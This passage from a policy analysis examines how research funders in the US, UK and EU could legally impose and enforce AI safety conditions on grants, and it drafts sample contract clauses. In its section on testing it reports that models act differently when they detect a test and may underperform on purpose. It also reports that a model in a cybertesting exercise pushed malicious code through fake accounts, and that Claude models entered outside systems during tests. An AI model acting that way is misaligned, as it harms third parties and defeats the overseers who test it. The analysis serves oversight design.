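Both programmes mainly fund safety research, but ARIA came close to imposing a safety duty in one part of its programme. It planned a single £18 million grant for a new lab that would train AI systems, and asked applicants how they would govern and secure the lab as well as what they would study. This was sensible, because a lab that builds powerful AI for safety research can still lose control of it or have it stolen. But ARIA asked this as part of the competition, and the winner's plans would be binding only if ARIA put them in the contract.

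The AI Security Institute also runs a Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and has unusually strong terms. It offers universities and non-profits up to £200,000 per project and normally pays at the end, once it has approved a final evaluation report. Until then, grantees must report against agreed performance measures and attend regular progress meetings. The fund can withhold the whole grant, whereas Wellcome raised compliance with its open-access rule by withholding a final payment of about 10%. But grantees have to pay salaries for months before they receive any money, which may be too hard for a small non-profit. The institute may agree to pay in stages, depending on a project's length, nature and scope, though only after the team has completed each stage.

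The institute advertises a duty to deliver good research but no particular rule on how grantees must contain a dangerous model. It already has much of what other funders lack, though. Its staff understand AI well enough to help applicants improve their proposals, they meet grantees during the project, and they control the funding. If the flaw-finding lab had a Challenge Fund grant, the institute could require it to keep its agents offline and ask for the network logs at the next progress meeting, whereas NSF would have to find people who could read them.

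| Funder | Requirement | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies surveyed by Bateyko and Levy | AI-specific disclosure, discouragement or bans in nine of 407 calls | Agency staff and reviewers | Weaker application, or no money for the banned use |
| NSF: ethics and society | Discussion of risks, ordered by Congress but apparently not yet in force | NSF, advised by reviewers | May affect the funding decision |
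| NSF: research security | Training, disclosure of foreign support, no malign recruitment schemes | University officials certify; NSF can demand documents | Ineligibility; liability for false certification |
| UKRI | Ethical approval where the research needs it | Mainly the university | Work cannot begin without the approval |
| European Commission | Ethics self-assessment; account of technical robustness | Outside experts and officials | Changes to the project, reduced funding or termination |
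| China | Ethics committee approval; second review for listed AI systems | The institution's committee, then outside experts | Termination, repayment, temporary ban from public funding |
| AI Security Institute Challenge Fund | Progress reports and a final evaluation report | The institute's staff | No payment until they approve the report |

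## Do funders have the legal power to impose and enforce a safety condition?

An American agency could lawfully require the flaw-finding lab to test its agents before releasing them, if Congress has given the agency enough authority and the lab knows about the duty when it accepts the money. A rule on what the lab may publish would be much easier to challenge in court. Agencies can impose a wide range of penalties for breaches. But an agency's leaders can drop a safety condition that exists only in the agency's own terms, and in 2026 the White House tried to give political appointees far more control over grants.

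### Authority from Congress

Congress controls federal spending, and an agency can attach conditions to its grants only with authority from Congress. The Congressional Research Service therefore ranks the statute behind a programme first in authority, above regulations and award terms.

HUD ran into this limit in 2025, when it and the Department of Transportation added conditions to grants they had already awarded to local governments. Among other things, the new terms required recipients to certify that none of their programmes broke antidiscrimination law, and barred them from using homelessness grants to promote "gender ideology". Thirty-one cities, counties and local agencies sued.

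In *County of King v. Turner* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept most of these conditions on hold while the lawsuit continues. HUD had relied on a clause that lets it set other terms to run its homelessness programme in "an effective and efficient manner". Two of the three judges read the clause as covering only terms that help the programme achieve what Congress wanted, such as rehousing people. The third, Patrick Bumatay, thought it covered HUD's terms too, reasoning that money spent on unrelated political causes can't be spent on housing.

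A safety condition on AI research would be easier to defend than a gender-related condition on homelessness funding. NSF could also cite Congress's 2022 instruction to consider foreseeable risks to society. But Congress told NSF only to "encourage" grantees to update their account of those risks during a project. The Ninth Circuit generally assumes that when Congress lists some requirements, it means to exclude others, so a university could argue that Congress chose to encourage rather than compel. A statute that mentioned safety tests would remove the doubt.

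The judges also objected that the antidiscrimination terms covered everything a local government did, including programmes that received no federal money. They would allow the same terms if they covered only federally funded programmes. A funder that required a university-wide assurance on AI could face the same objection. NIH has long applied its biosafety guidelines to privately funded work on engineered DNA, and universities routinely comply, but that doesn't show that a court would uphold a new rule for a company-funded AI lab.

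### Clear notice and a related purpose

The Constitution limits even the conditions that Congress itself attaches to grants. In Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman (1981), a resident of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities sued over how it treated her. Pennsylvania had accepted federal money under a statute that declared that such people had a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Supreme Court ruled that the declaration did not bind the state, because Congress had not clearly made it a condition of the money. The Court compared a grant to a contract, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms.

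A duty to "ensure that agents are safe" would be vulnerable on this ground, but a duty to run a named test before release and send the funder the results would not, as long as it was in the award from the start. AI tests go out of date quickly, so an agency will be tempted to require the named test "or an equivalent". The Ninth Circuit considered similar wording in a HUD term that required recipients to check immigration status with a federal system or a government-approved equivalent. The government's lawyer acknowledged that whether another system qualified would probably depend on later approval, and the court held that recipients could not knowingly accept such an uncertain duty. An AI funder would therefore need to say in advance how it will judge a substitute test.

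Vague wording is an even bigger problem in a rule on publication. "Do not publish dangerous results" gives a researcher very little idea of what the funder forbids. A condition such as "Do not release the trained agent if it breaks into more than two of the ten test systems" is clear enough.

A condition must also relate to the purpose of the programme. In 1984 Congress passed a law withholding 5% of highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that safe travel was one of the main reasons for building highways and that drinking ages affected road safety, partly because young people drove across state lines to drink.

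This legal test is lenient, and both kinds of rule would pass it if they covered only the funded AI project. The results of safety tests would show whether the lab's agents are dangerous, and a limit on release would deal with a danger the grant had helped create. It would be harder to justify making a soil scientist's grant depend on what the university's AI lab does.

The Court added in Dole that financial pressure can be great enough to amount to compulsion. The threatened loss of five per cent of highway money did not reach that point, but in 2012 the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing funds for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. That ruling protects state governments, so a private university would struggle to rely on it. A state university might try to rely on it if an agency threatened all its grants because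 one lab missed a test.

### Rules on what researchers may say

Free speech is the main obstacle to a rule on publication. Under a 2003 law, the US government paid organisations to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, provided they did not spend the money on promoting prostitution and adopted a policy explicitly opposing it. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the second condition because it made organisations adopt the government's view as their own, even when they were spending private money. Congress can decide what a programme pays for, but it cannot use the funding to control what recipients say outside the programme.

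A rule requiring the flaw-finding lab to test its agents and report the results should survive this, because it concerns government-funded work and doesn't require anyone to hold an opinion. A rule requiring the university to publicly oppose the open release of powerful AI models would almost certainly fail, as would a rule about what the lab's members publish from privately funded projects.

The difficult cases are rules about publishing the funded work. In 1991 Stanford University challenged an NIH contract for research on an artificial heart device. The contract let officials stop researchers from publishing preliminary results, for example if the results might lead people to wrong conclusions that endangered public health. A federal trial judge ruled for Stanford, finding the restriction too vague and a violation of free speech. This is only one trial court's decision, but a funder that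 reserved the right to block any paper it considered unsafe would be claiming much the same power.

A narrower rule would have a better chance in court. The funder could require the lab to withhold working attack code until the software's maker has fixed the flaw, but let the lab publish everything else. It could also restrict the release of the trained agent but not the paper describing it. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it is less clear whether that protection extends to a trained model, which consists largely of numbers.

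Universities also have a practical reason to resist such rules. US export controls largely exempt research that scientists are free to publish. A lab that accepted a restriction on publication could lose the exemption, and might then need a government licence before some of its foreign students could work on the project.

### From a delayed payment to debarment

If an inspector finds that the lab has connected its test machines to the internet, in breach of its award, the agency would normally start by imposing specific conditions, such as requiring a monthly copy of the network logs. If these are not enough, federal grant rules let the agency withhold payments until the lab disconnects the machines.

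The agency can also disallow a cost, which means refusing to pay for the activity that broke the rules. If the lab spent $80,000 on computing for an experiment on the connected machines, the university would have to cover that from other funds. This penalty suits safety breaches quite well, because more ambitious unsafe experiments usually cost more to run. The agency can disallow costs and recover money even after closing the award, so it has some leverage over a lab that releases an agent in the last week of a project. But it would have to tie the release to a particular cost, and posting a file online costs almost nothing.

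For more serious breaches, the agency can suspend or terminate all or part of the award and refuse to fund the next stage. Whenever the agency acts on a breach, it must give the recipient a chance to object. It also reports a termination for breach to a federal database that other agencies consult before making awards, so the recipient may find it harder to get funding elsewhere.

Debarment excludes a person or an organisation from grants and contracts across the federal government. It usually lasts up to three years, though EcoHealth Alliance was debarred for five. An agency can seek it when a recipient wilfully or repeatedly violates the terms of an award. Under the rules, however, debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish, so a lab that had replaced its director and rebuilt its network would have a good argument against it.

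### When the signature is false

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a university official certified a safety test that never took place, and a court put the government's loss at $400,000, the university would owe $1.2 million before penalties. An honest but mistaken judgement that an agent was safe would not violate the Act, so the certification should state what the lab did rather than how safe the result is.

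The Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In 2019 Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle such a lawsuit. Joseph Thomas, a former Duke lab analyst, alleged that a colleague had fabricated data on the lungs of mice and that the university had used the data in applications and reports for federal grants. Thomas received $33.75 million, or 30% of the settlement. The case ended without a ruling on whether Duke was liable.

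This could make a safety condition much easier to enforce, because an agency with few inspectors would have help from people inside the lab. A doctoral student who knew nobody had run the test would have a strong financial reason to report the omission. But the Supreme Court held in 2000 that private individuals cannot bring these lawsuits against states, which protects many state universities, where much American AI research takes place.

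The broken requirement must also be material, meaning that it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that paying despite knowing about a violation is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. For example, NIH kept funding trials by researchers who had not posted their earlier results. An agency that ignores breaches of a safety condition therefore weakens both its own authority and any later fraud case.

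Agencies have tried to settle in advance whether a requirement is material by making recipients agree that it is. The Ninth Circuit blocked HUD and the Department of Transportation from doing so, because neither the antidiscrimination statute nor the False Claims Act appeared to authorise it, and because courts decide what is material from the facts of each case. The government's July 2026 policy on dangerous biology contains a similar agreement. The ruling doesn't cover that policy, but a university could use much of the same reasoning to challenge it.

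### The 2026 grant rule

On 29 May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed to rewrite the rules for nearly all federal grants. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would require "senior appointees" to review each discretionary award, meaning one where the agency chooses the recipient, before the agency could make it. They would check, among other things, that the award advances the president's policy priorities. Peer reviewers would still give advice, but according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), appointees would be instructed not to defer to it routinely.

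OMB also wanted nearly every discretionary award to allow termination for convenience. Agencies can already end many grants that no longer serve their priorities. The new wording would let an agency end a grant whenever that served its interest, based on its priorities at the time. The agency would have to give a brief reason, but not the hearing or appeal it must offer when it alleges a breach. A university could sue in the US Court of Federal Claims, which can generally award money but not order an agency to restart a project.

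The administration argues that elected leaders should answer for how the government spends public money. OMB says that spending on grants has grown enormously while oversight has not kept up, and that agencies used grants between 2021 and 2024 to promote causes most Americans did not support. It cites a 2024 Senate committee report that classified 27% of that year's new NSF grants as promoting diversity programmes or other far-left views, up from 0.29% in 2021. The committee may have counted some grants only because the applicants wrote about underrepresented groups, which NSF's broader impacts criterion then encouraged them to do. OMB's examples of waste also include laboratories that do gain-of-function research, which many people outside the administration consider dangerous.

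OMB points out that the government has long been able to terminate contracts for its own convenience, and sees no reason to treat grants differently. It says that recipients would know about the termination clause when they accepted the money, and that the government would still pay allowable costs from before the termination. OMB adds that the clause would satisfy the test in Dole even if that test applied, since anyone who dislikes the clause can decline the grant.

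Critics of the OMB rule mainly fear the loss of merit review. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that the rule would politicise both the choice of recipients and the cancellation of their grants. AIBS, the biologists' institute that has campaigned against the rule, adds that OMB admits it could not quantify the costs. A handful of appointees also could not carefully read the thousands of proposals that NSF funds each year, so they would probably rely on summaries or search for suspicious words.

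The administration is right that peer reviewers should not always have the last word. A panel of software experts might give top marks to a brilliant but very dangerous project from the flaw-finding lab, and somebody outside the panel should be able to stop it. An AI safety condition would itself override scientific merit in such cases, but through a published rule that applicants can read beforehand. An appointee applying the president's priorities can reject a project for reasons that applicants could not have foreseen.

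### Half a million comments and a temporary block

The public had until 13 July to respond, and OMB received 496,769 comments, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. This total is a poor measure of public opinion because campaign groups supply template letters. AIBS itself warns supporters who write to Congress that officials often count identical letters only once. But the opposition was well organised, and Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported that opponents were threatening to sue.

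Congress then barred OMB from finalising the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December. The Senate added the block to a government funding bill, which it passed by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August. The House had earlier passed a version without the block, but accepted the Senate's by 370 to 48 on 1 September. President Trump signed it the next day, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Many members presumably voted for the bill mainly to avoid a shutdown, so the margins exaggerate support for the block. Some Republicans did object to the proposal itself. The title of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *OMB Should Not Be Involved in Agency Decisions on Grant Awards* (2026) gives the view of the committee's Republican chair, Susan Collins.

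NSF had meanwhile written parts of the proposal into its own draft rulebook. In November, after reviewing thousands of comments, it removed the provisions that were based solely on OMB's plan. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) indicates that the removal may be temporary. NSF is one of the agencies that joined OMB's proposal, so a final rule would apply to it whatever its own rulebook contains. AIBS reports that other agencies are still moving to adopt parts of the proposal as their own policy.

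In early December, none of the proposed funding bills extended the block, according to *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal to scientists. Collins and some House Democrats have supported extending it. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule once it has finished with the comments, though the rule generally could not take effect for at least another 30 days.

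### A power to add and to remove

Some of what OMB proposed would be useful for AI safety. An agency could suspend a project for up to 90 days, which might be long enough to find out how an agent had escaped. It could also impose conditions on a whole programme when it identified elevated risks across it. If it emerged that one lab's agent could shut down a hospital network, the agency might order every lab in the programme to isolate its machines without waiting for the next round of awards. However, a newly discovered AI capability might not count as such a risk, and the agency would need the recipient's agreement to impose conditions unrelated to risk.

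However, the agency could lift the same conditions once it decided that the risk had passed. The proposal would also require agencies to review their own special requirements periodically for unnecessary ones and tell OMB each year which they had removed. An agency that had written a safety duty for its AI grants would therefore have to reconsider it repeatedly, and whether the duty survived would depend on whether the administration in office thought AI dangerous.

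Termination for convenience can weaken a safety condition even if the condition stays in the grant. Suppose complying costs a lab $60,000, and the lab would lose a final payment of $120,000 if it were caught and punished for a breach. The lab complies if it expects the funder to catch and punish more than half of all breaches. Now suppose the lab sees a one-in-four chance that the funder will cancel the grant before the final payment for reasons other than a breach. The expected value of that payment falls to $90,000, so the funder must catch and punish more than two-thirds of breaches to have the same effect.

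An agency that can end a grant without alleging a breach may stop trying to prove breaches. If NSF cancelled the flaw-finding grant because it was "no longer in the national interest", other labs would not learn whether the agents had escaped or the professor had displeased an official, so they would not know what to change.

Congress could make a safety condition more durable by putting it in a statute, which no agency or White House office can repeal. But Congress is slow to correct a technical rule that turns out to be wrong. It could put the duty to test in the statute and let an agency choose the tests, though an agency hostile to the condition could then choose very easy ones.

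### Britain and the European Union

UKRI faces fewer legal obstacles than NSF. Under the standard terms of all its research grants to universities, UKRI can change the terms, impose financial sanctions for breaches, and suspend or end a grant. If it ends one early, it gives reasonable notice and covers commitments that the university cannot avoid. Britain has no equivalent of the American cases on spending conditions. UKRI must still act reasonably and within its statutory powers, and a researcher could argue that a ban on publication disproportionately restricted free expression under the Human Rights Act.

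UKRI also has some protection from ministers. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which created it, requires ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle, under which funders should choose between individual proposals by evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review. A minister who ordered UKRI to reject the flaw-finding lab would have a weak legal case. But ministers provide UKRI's budget and can direct how it divides the money, and having regard to a principle is a weaker duty than following it. The principle also covers the choice of projects, not the general terms of grants, so it would not prevent UKRI from adopting a safety condition or protect that condition from a government that wanted to remove it.

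The European Commission has the most detailed contractual powers. Under the model grant agreement, the standard contract for Horizon Europe, it can reject costs, suspend payments or the whole project, end a team member's participation, and recover money already paid. It can also reduce a grant in proportion to how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. A lab that left its machines online for a weekend might lose a small share of its funding, while one that left them online for a year might lose most of it. The Commission should find this penalty easier to use than the largest American ones, because it can choose something between a warning and a ruinous penalty. The recipient normally has 30 days to comment before the Commission confirms a reduction.

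Breaching ethics duties can trigger these penalties, and those duties have a firmer basis than an American agency's terms. The EU regulation behind Horizon Europe requires the Commission to reject or end projects that it finds ethically unacceptable. A new Commission could not remove that rule alone, because the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. But the rule covers only Horizon Europe, and Parliament and the member states will have to agree on the rules again for the programme that starts in 2028.

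The model agreement also allows limits on publication. Teams must normally share their results as soon as they can, but security rules and other legitimate interests can justify withholding some of them. Under these terms, the Commission could bar the flaw-finding lab from releasing its agents online, provided it wrote the restriction into the agreement before the lab signed.

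## What could a binding AI safety condition say?

The most obvious safety condition is "The recipient shall ensure that its AI systems are aligned", but no careful university official could sign it, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a system will always pursue the goals its developers intend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that "alignment is not solved" in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A binding condition therefore has to require something an inspector can check, such as where the lab runs its agents and what it does before releasing them.

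### Why passing a test proves little

A test can show that a system misbehaves, but not that it never will. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage by four AI models and confirmed none. But they could try only a limited range of situations, and the models may have behaved well because they detected the test.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) says that some models that notice a test hide what they can do or act more cooperatively than usual. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference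 to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds, a funder that announced its test could get a much better score than the model deserved.

Anthropic has looked for the same problem inside its models. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A funder would need to know that before relying on a passed safety test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers earlier models, lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

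A university's agent may be worse than Anthropic's best models at telling when it is being tested, but a funder can't count on that, because many labs start from a strong model that someone else trained.

Demanding a certificate of alignment from universities would be especially awkward for NSF, because it should be paying them to work out how to produce one. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) suggests research on how to define safety requirements and how to certify that AI systems meet them.

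### Results, procedures and reports

Some outcomes are much easier to check than alignment. The award could bar agents from entering any computer outside an approved list, and the lab's logs would reveal a breach. This is a duty of result, which requires an outcome and leaves the method to the lab. However, the funder learns of a breach only after it has happened. A lab with a clean record may also have been lucky, and a lab that expects punishment for any breach has a reason not to read its logs.

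A duty of process requires the lab to take certain steps, such as keeping its agents off the internet, so an inspector can find a fault before it causes harm. UK AISI learned the value of such precautions in the summer of 2026 while testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. It had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. It concludes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless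 of whether they behave as expected".

A promise to isolate the machines isn't enough, because the people making it may be mistaken. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked and discovered only while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. A search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. So a condition should require somebody to try to reach the internet from the supposedly isolated machines, and require the lab to keep full logs.

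Process duties can also become mere paperwork. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's procedures and documents, not how its systems behave. The paper also criticises a New York City law that requires employers to have their hiring algorithms audited for bias every year. Fewer than 5% of the employers covered published an audit. Those that did reported acceptable results, but because the law relies on overall ratios, an algorithm can pass and still treat a particular group badly at a particular stage. A funder should therefore choose steps that bear directly on the danger, such as trying to get online from a test machine, over steps that mostly don't, such as adopting a policy on responsible AI.

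A duty of disclosure requires the lab to tell someone what it did or found. An official can easily see whether a report has arrived, but not whether it is complete. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes eight compulsory duties for alignment researchers, several of which would make disclosures harder to fake. Researchers would register their hypotheses before the experiment and keep logs that show any tampering. A hostile team would try to replicate each major safety claim before anyone relied on it. Reviewers would grade the work by what they could verify themselves, and funders should do the same.

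Medicine offers some evidence that disclosure can change what researchers claim. In 2005 the editors of leading journals began requiring researchers to register clinical trials in advance, and registrations tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials in which the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% once registration became compulsory. Heart medicine changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But researchers who have named their outcome in advance can't quietly switch to a more favorable one.

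*Epistemic Norms* also recommends that researchers release their code and trained models. If a safety condition required this, the flaw-finding lab would have to publish a tool for breaking into computers. The lab should instead show such tools to the funder or an outside tester.

### What should trigger the duty?

A funder has to decide which projects a condition covers. Computing power is the most convenient measure because a lab's bills show how much it used. A computing threshold makes sense for companies that train the largest models, but it would miss the flaw-finding lab, which can download a strong model and train it further at a small fraction of the computing cost of building one.

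Basing the condition on what the agent can do would tie it much more closely to the danger. But a lab would have to test its agent to learn whether the condition applied, and the agent might do badly on purpose. If the duty starts only when a test finds something dangerous, the lab also has a reason to delay testing.

Autonomy, meaning how much the agent does without a person's approval, is easier to establish because the lab decides it. An inspector can see whether the software waits for someone to approve each command. The lab could evade this trigger by paying a student to approve every command without review, so the rule would have to require that the person be able to understand the command and refuse it.

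Access to the internet or to laboratory equipment is the most practical trigger. An inspector can check whether a project has it, and the accidents at AISI and Anthropic both depended on it. But it doesn't cover a lab that keeps its agent offline for three years and then posts it on a public website, so release has to be a trigger as well.

A safety condition should not apply only at release. According to UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge while developers are still building their systems. AISI is writing about the most advanced companies, and few university projects resemble theirs. Still, an agent that can run commands by itself can do damage in its first week of training, so a containment rule that applies only at release is of little use.

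### Who checks, and who may publish?

Outside evaluators of AI companies have often worked on terms that a public funder should avoid. METR's staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. When a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it chooses to let through. Anthropic didn't veto or redact anything, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that they changed none of their conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from the company's own report, and they expect better terms in future.

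Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited three AI systems in Latin America, but the bodies that commissioned the audits published only one. In one of the unpublished reports, the auditors found that a national system that scored 3.9 million children for risk of harm mainly detected poverty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, pay for it from the project's budget and guarantee publication in the contract. They know of no major funder of AI in poorer countries that does this. As an auditing organisation, Eticas would benefit from compulsory audits, but the unpublished reports are still a good argument for guaranteeing publication.

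Evaluators also need to see more than the agent's answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that outsiders need access to a model's internal workings to detect when it recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. Companies may resist giving this access because their models are valuable secrets, but a university lab that plans to publish its model has much less reason to refuse.

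Money and staff are a harder problem. In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) ranked audits and assessments before deployment among the policies likely to do the most good, but also among the hardest to introduce, partly because agreed standards and qualified people were scarce. There are more evaluators now, but if a funder required outside tests from all its AI grantees at once, many of the tests would probably be bad. The funder should start with the few projects that most need testing.

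### A fixed share of the budget

Instead of specifying tests, a funder could require each grantee to spend a set share of its money on safety. The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their budgets to assessing and reducing risks, according to Scimex's summary, *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* Governments are far below that share. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that Brazil's national AI plan, worth about $4.25 billion, allocates less than 0.5% to oversight and governance.

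There is a good economic case for publicly funding safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such research has high initial costs and that much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it, so companies will probably do too little. This is a much stronger reason for NSF to fund more safety research than to make every grantee do some. A team that uses AI to predict crop yields may have no sensible way to spend a third of its grant on safety, and would relabel its ordinary accuracy tests to reach the target.

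A third of a $1.2 million grant to the flaw-finding lab would be $400,000. The isolated machines and the tester cost $60,000, or 5% of the grant. Nobody has shown that spending the other $340,000 at the lab would improve safety more than a separate grant to people who study containment.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate what share of its computing power an AI company should spend on safety research. The answer depends on what the safety research displaces and when. In one version, taking computing power from customers early on does almost as well as the best rule tested that could also take it from other research. But the model assumes that how much the company learns about safety depends on the share it spends, not the amount. That seems doubtful for a small grant, where 5% might not pay for one competent tester.

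Supporters of a fixed share can reply that an accountant can check it, and that labs cut safety work first when money runs short. The second point is a good one, but a funder can address it by costing the specific tasks it wants and forbidding the lab to spend that money on anything else.

### A committee with a veto

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving a committee at each university the power to stop others from using dangerous AI research. Their main concern is military use and mass surveillance. They draft a condition that NSF could impose, requiring every institution with a grant to set up a dual-use committee with at least two academics, an expert in ethics or policy, and two representatives of communities the research might affect. The committee would review all NSF-funded research "involving autonomous systems" before the researchers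 published it, licensed it or took a commercial partner. Universities that broke the rules could lose their eligibility for future grants.

Their sample charter is more detailed than most proposals of this kind. A veto would need five votes from a committee of eight. Any academic at the university or any outside community representative could start a case, and the committee would have 30 days to decide it and would publish its reasons. Researchers could appeal to a separate board, which could overturn a decision for errors of fact or procedure, and the committee would review every veto each year. The community representatives would be paid and have their own lawyer. The committee would have considerably more power than Stanford's ethics panel, which could only recommend that the funder withhold money.

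An inspector could easily check that the committee exists, meets and publishes its decisions. It is much less clear which projects the committee would cover. "Autonomous systems" might mean armed drones or robot vacuum cleaners. Sahoo and colleagues say that the veto should not apply to publication, but their NSF condition requires the committee to review research before publication. If the committee could hold a paper back, the university would have a strong free speech case against the condition.

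One of their sample triggers would also penalise researchers for openly discussing weapons. The committee could veto research that applies directly to autonomous weapons if a defence agency paid for it, if defence organisations had approached the researcher, or if the publication explicitly discussed weapons. A researcher with no military contacts could therefore avoid the veto by not mentioning weapons in the paper. The trigger might not cover the flaw-finding lab at all, since criminals are more likely than armies to misuse that lab's work.

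Sahoo and colleagues also say that when a university accepts military or other explicitly dual-use funding, the committee has 30 days to object, and that silence counts as permission. This protects researchers from indefinite delay. But a university that disliked its committee could let the deadline pass by not helping it schedule a meeting.

Their paper includes a small mathematical model that seems to show how much better a veto works than ethics review alone. It treats responsibility as something that gets weaker as more people share it. If *n* people or organisations have to act, and each coordinates with the next with probability α, then

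enforceability = αⁿ⁻¹ / n

Sahoo and colleagues set α at 0.95 and *n* at 6, which gives an enforceability of 0.95⁵/6, or about 0.13. For the case with a veto, they set enforceability to 1 by definition instead of using the formula.

The model treats restraint, meaning how far researchers hold back from military work, in the same way. Without a veto, it calculates restraint from the costs and benefits of holding back, which gives 0.15 with the default figures. With a veto, the modeller sets restraint directly. The model then multiplies enforceability, restraint and the thoroughness of the ethics review to get the share of harm prevented. With the most thorough review possible, that share is about 2% without a veto (enforceability of 0.13 × restraint of 0.15) and 100% with a veto and restraint set to 1.

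The veto comes out ahead because the model assumes that it works. A real veto also needs several people to act. If it depended on the committee, the university and the funder, the original formula would give 0.95²/3, or about 0.30. I wouldn't take that figure seriously either, but it shows how much of the result comes from entering a 1. Sahoo and colleagues call it a toy model and acknowledge that real veto decisions need studying.

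Sahoo and colleagues respond to three objections, one of which is that governments or other hostile groups would capture the committees and use them to suppress research they disliked. They reply that the alternative is no governance and the certainty of continued militarisation, and they rely on narrow triggers, appeals and public records to limit abuse. The safeguards are sensible, but there are other alternatives. A funder can require containment and testing without giving anyone a general power to block research.

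Another objection is that reviews would delay research. A review is expected to take 30 to 60 days, which seems tolerable in a three-year project but less so in one of UKRI's one-year grants. The delay would be easier to justify if the committee reviewed only work that met a clear trigger.

The last objection is that the committees would have power over research without a democratic mandate. Sahoo and colleagues accept that this is a real difficulty and suggest elections among researchers or an open appointment process, with fixed terms and public meetings. But members elected by researchers would answer to the people they are supposed to restrain, not to the public.

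### One grant, clause by clause

As a hypothetical example, a funder gives the flaw-finding lab $1.2 million over three years. It pays $360,000 at the start of each year and the last $120,000 when it accepts the final report. The budget reserves $60,000 for isolated machines and an outside tester, whom the funder chooses and pays directly from that sum. In the first year, the lab will run its agents only on copies of old software.

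> 1. This condition applies when the recipient trains or modifies an AI agent that can run commands on a computer without a person approving each one.

The lab knows from the start that the clause covers it, and nobody has to predict how dangerous the agent will become. The clause does not cover a chemist who uses an ordinary commercial agent to draw graphs. It also does not cover a team that uses an unmodified agent to attack computers, so a programme that funds such work would need to add a trigger for it.

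> 2. The recipient shall run the agent only on machines that cannot reach the internet. The tester shall try to reach the internet from those machines before the first run and after every change to the network. The recipient shall keep logs of all the agent's commands where the agent cannot alter them.

At Anthropic, the people running the tests thought they were complying with something like the first sentence. A check like the one in the second sentence would probably have found the mistake.

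> 3. Before the first run, the recipient shall send the funder a list of the ways the agent could cause harm and, for each, a precaution that the tester can check.

The funder should supply the first few entries, such as theft of the trained agent and damage to the software it tries to repair. Otherwise the researchers may write only about hazards they already know, as the British nanoscientists did. A promise that "the team will remain vigilant" would not count as a precaution, because the tester couldn't check it.

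> 4. The tester shall run the agent against the ten systems listed in the annex before each yearly payment after the first and before any release. The recipient shall not release an agent that breaks into more than two of them. This clause continues for two years after the final payment.

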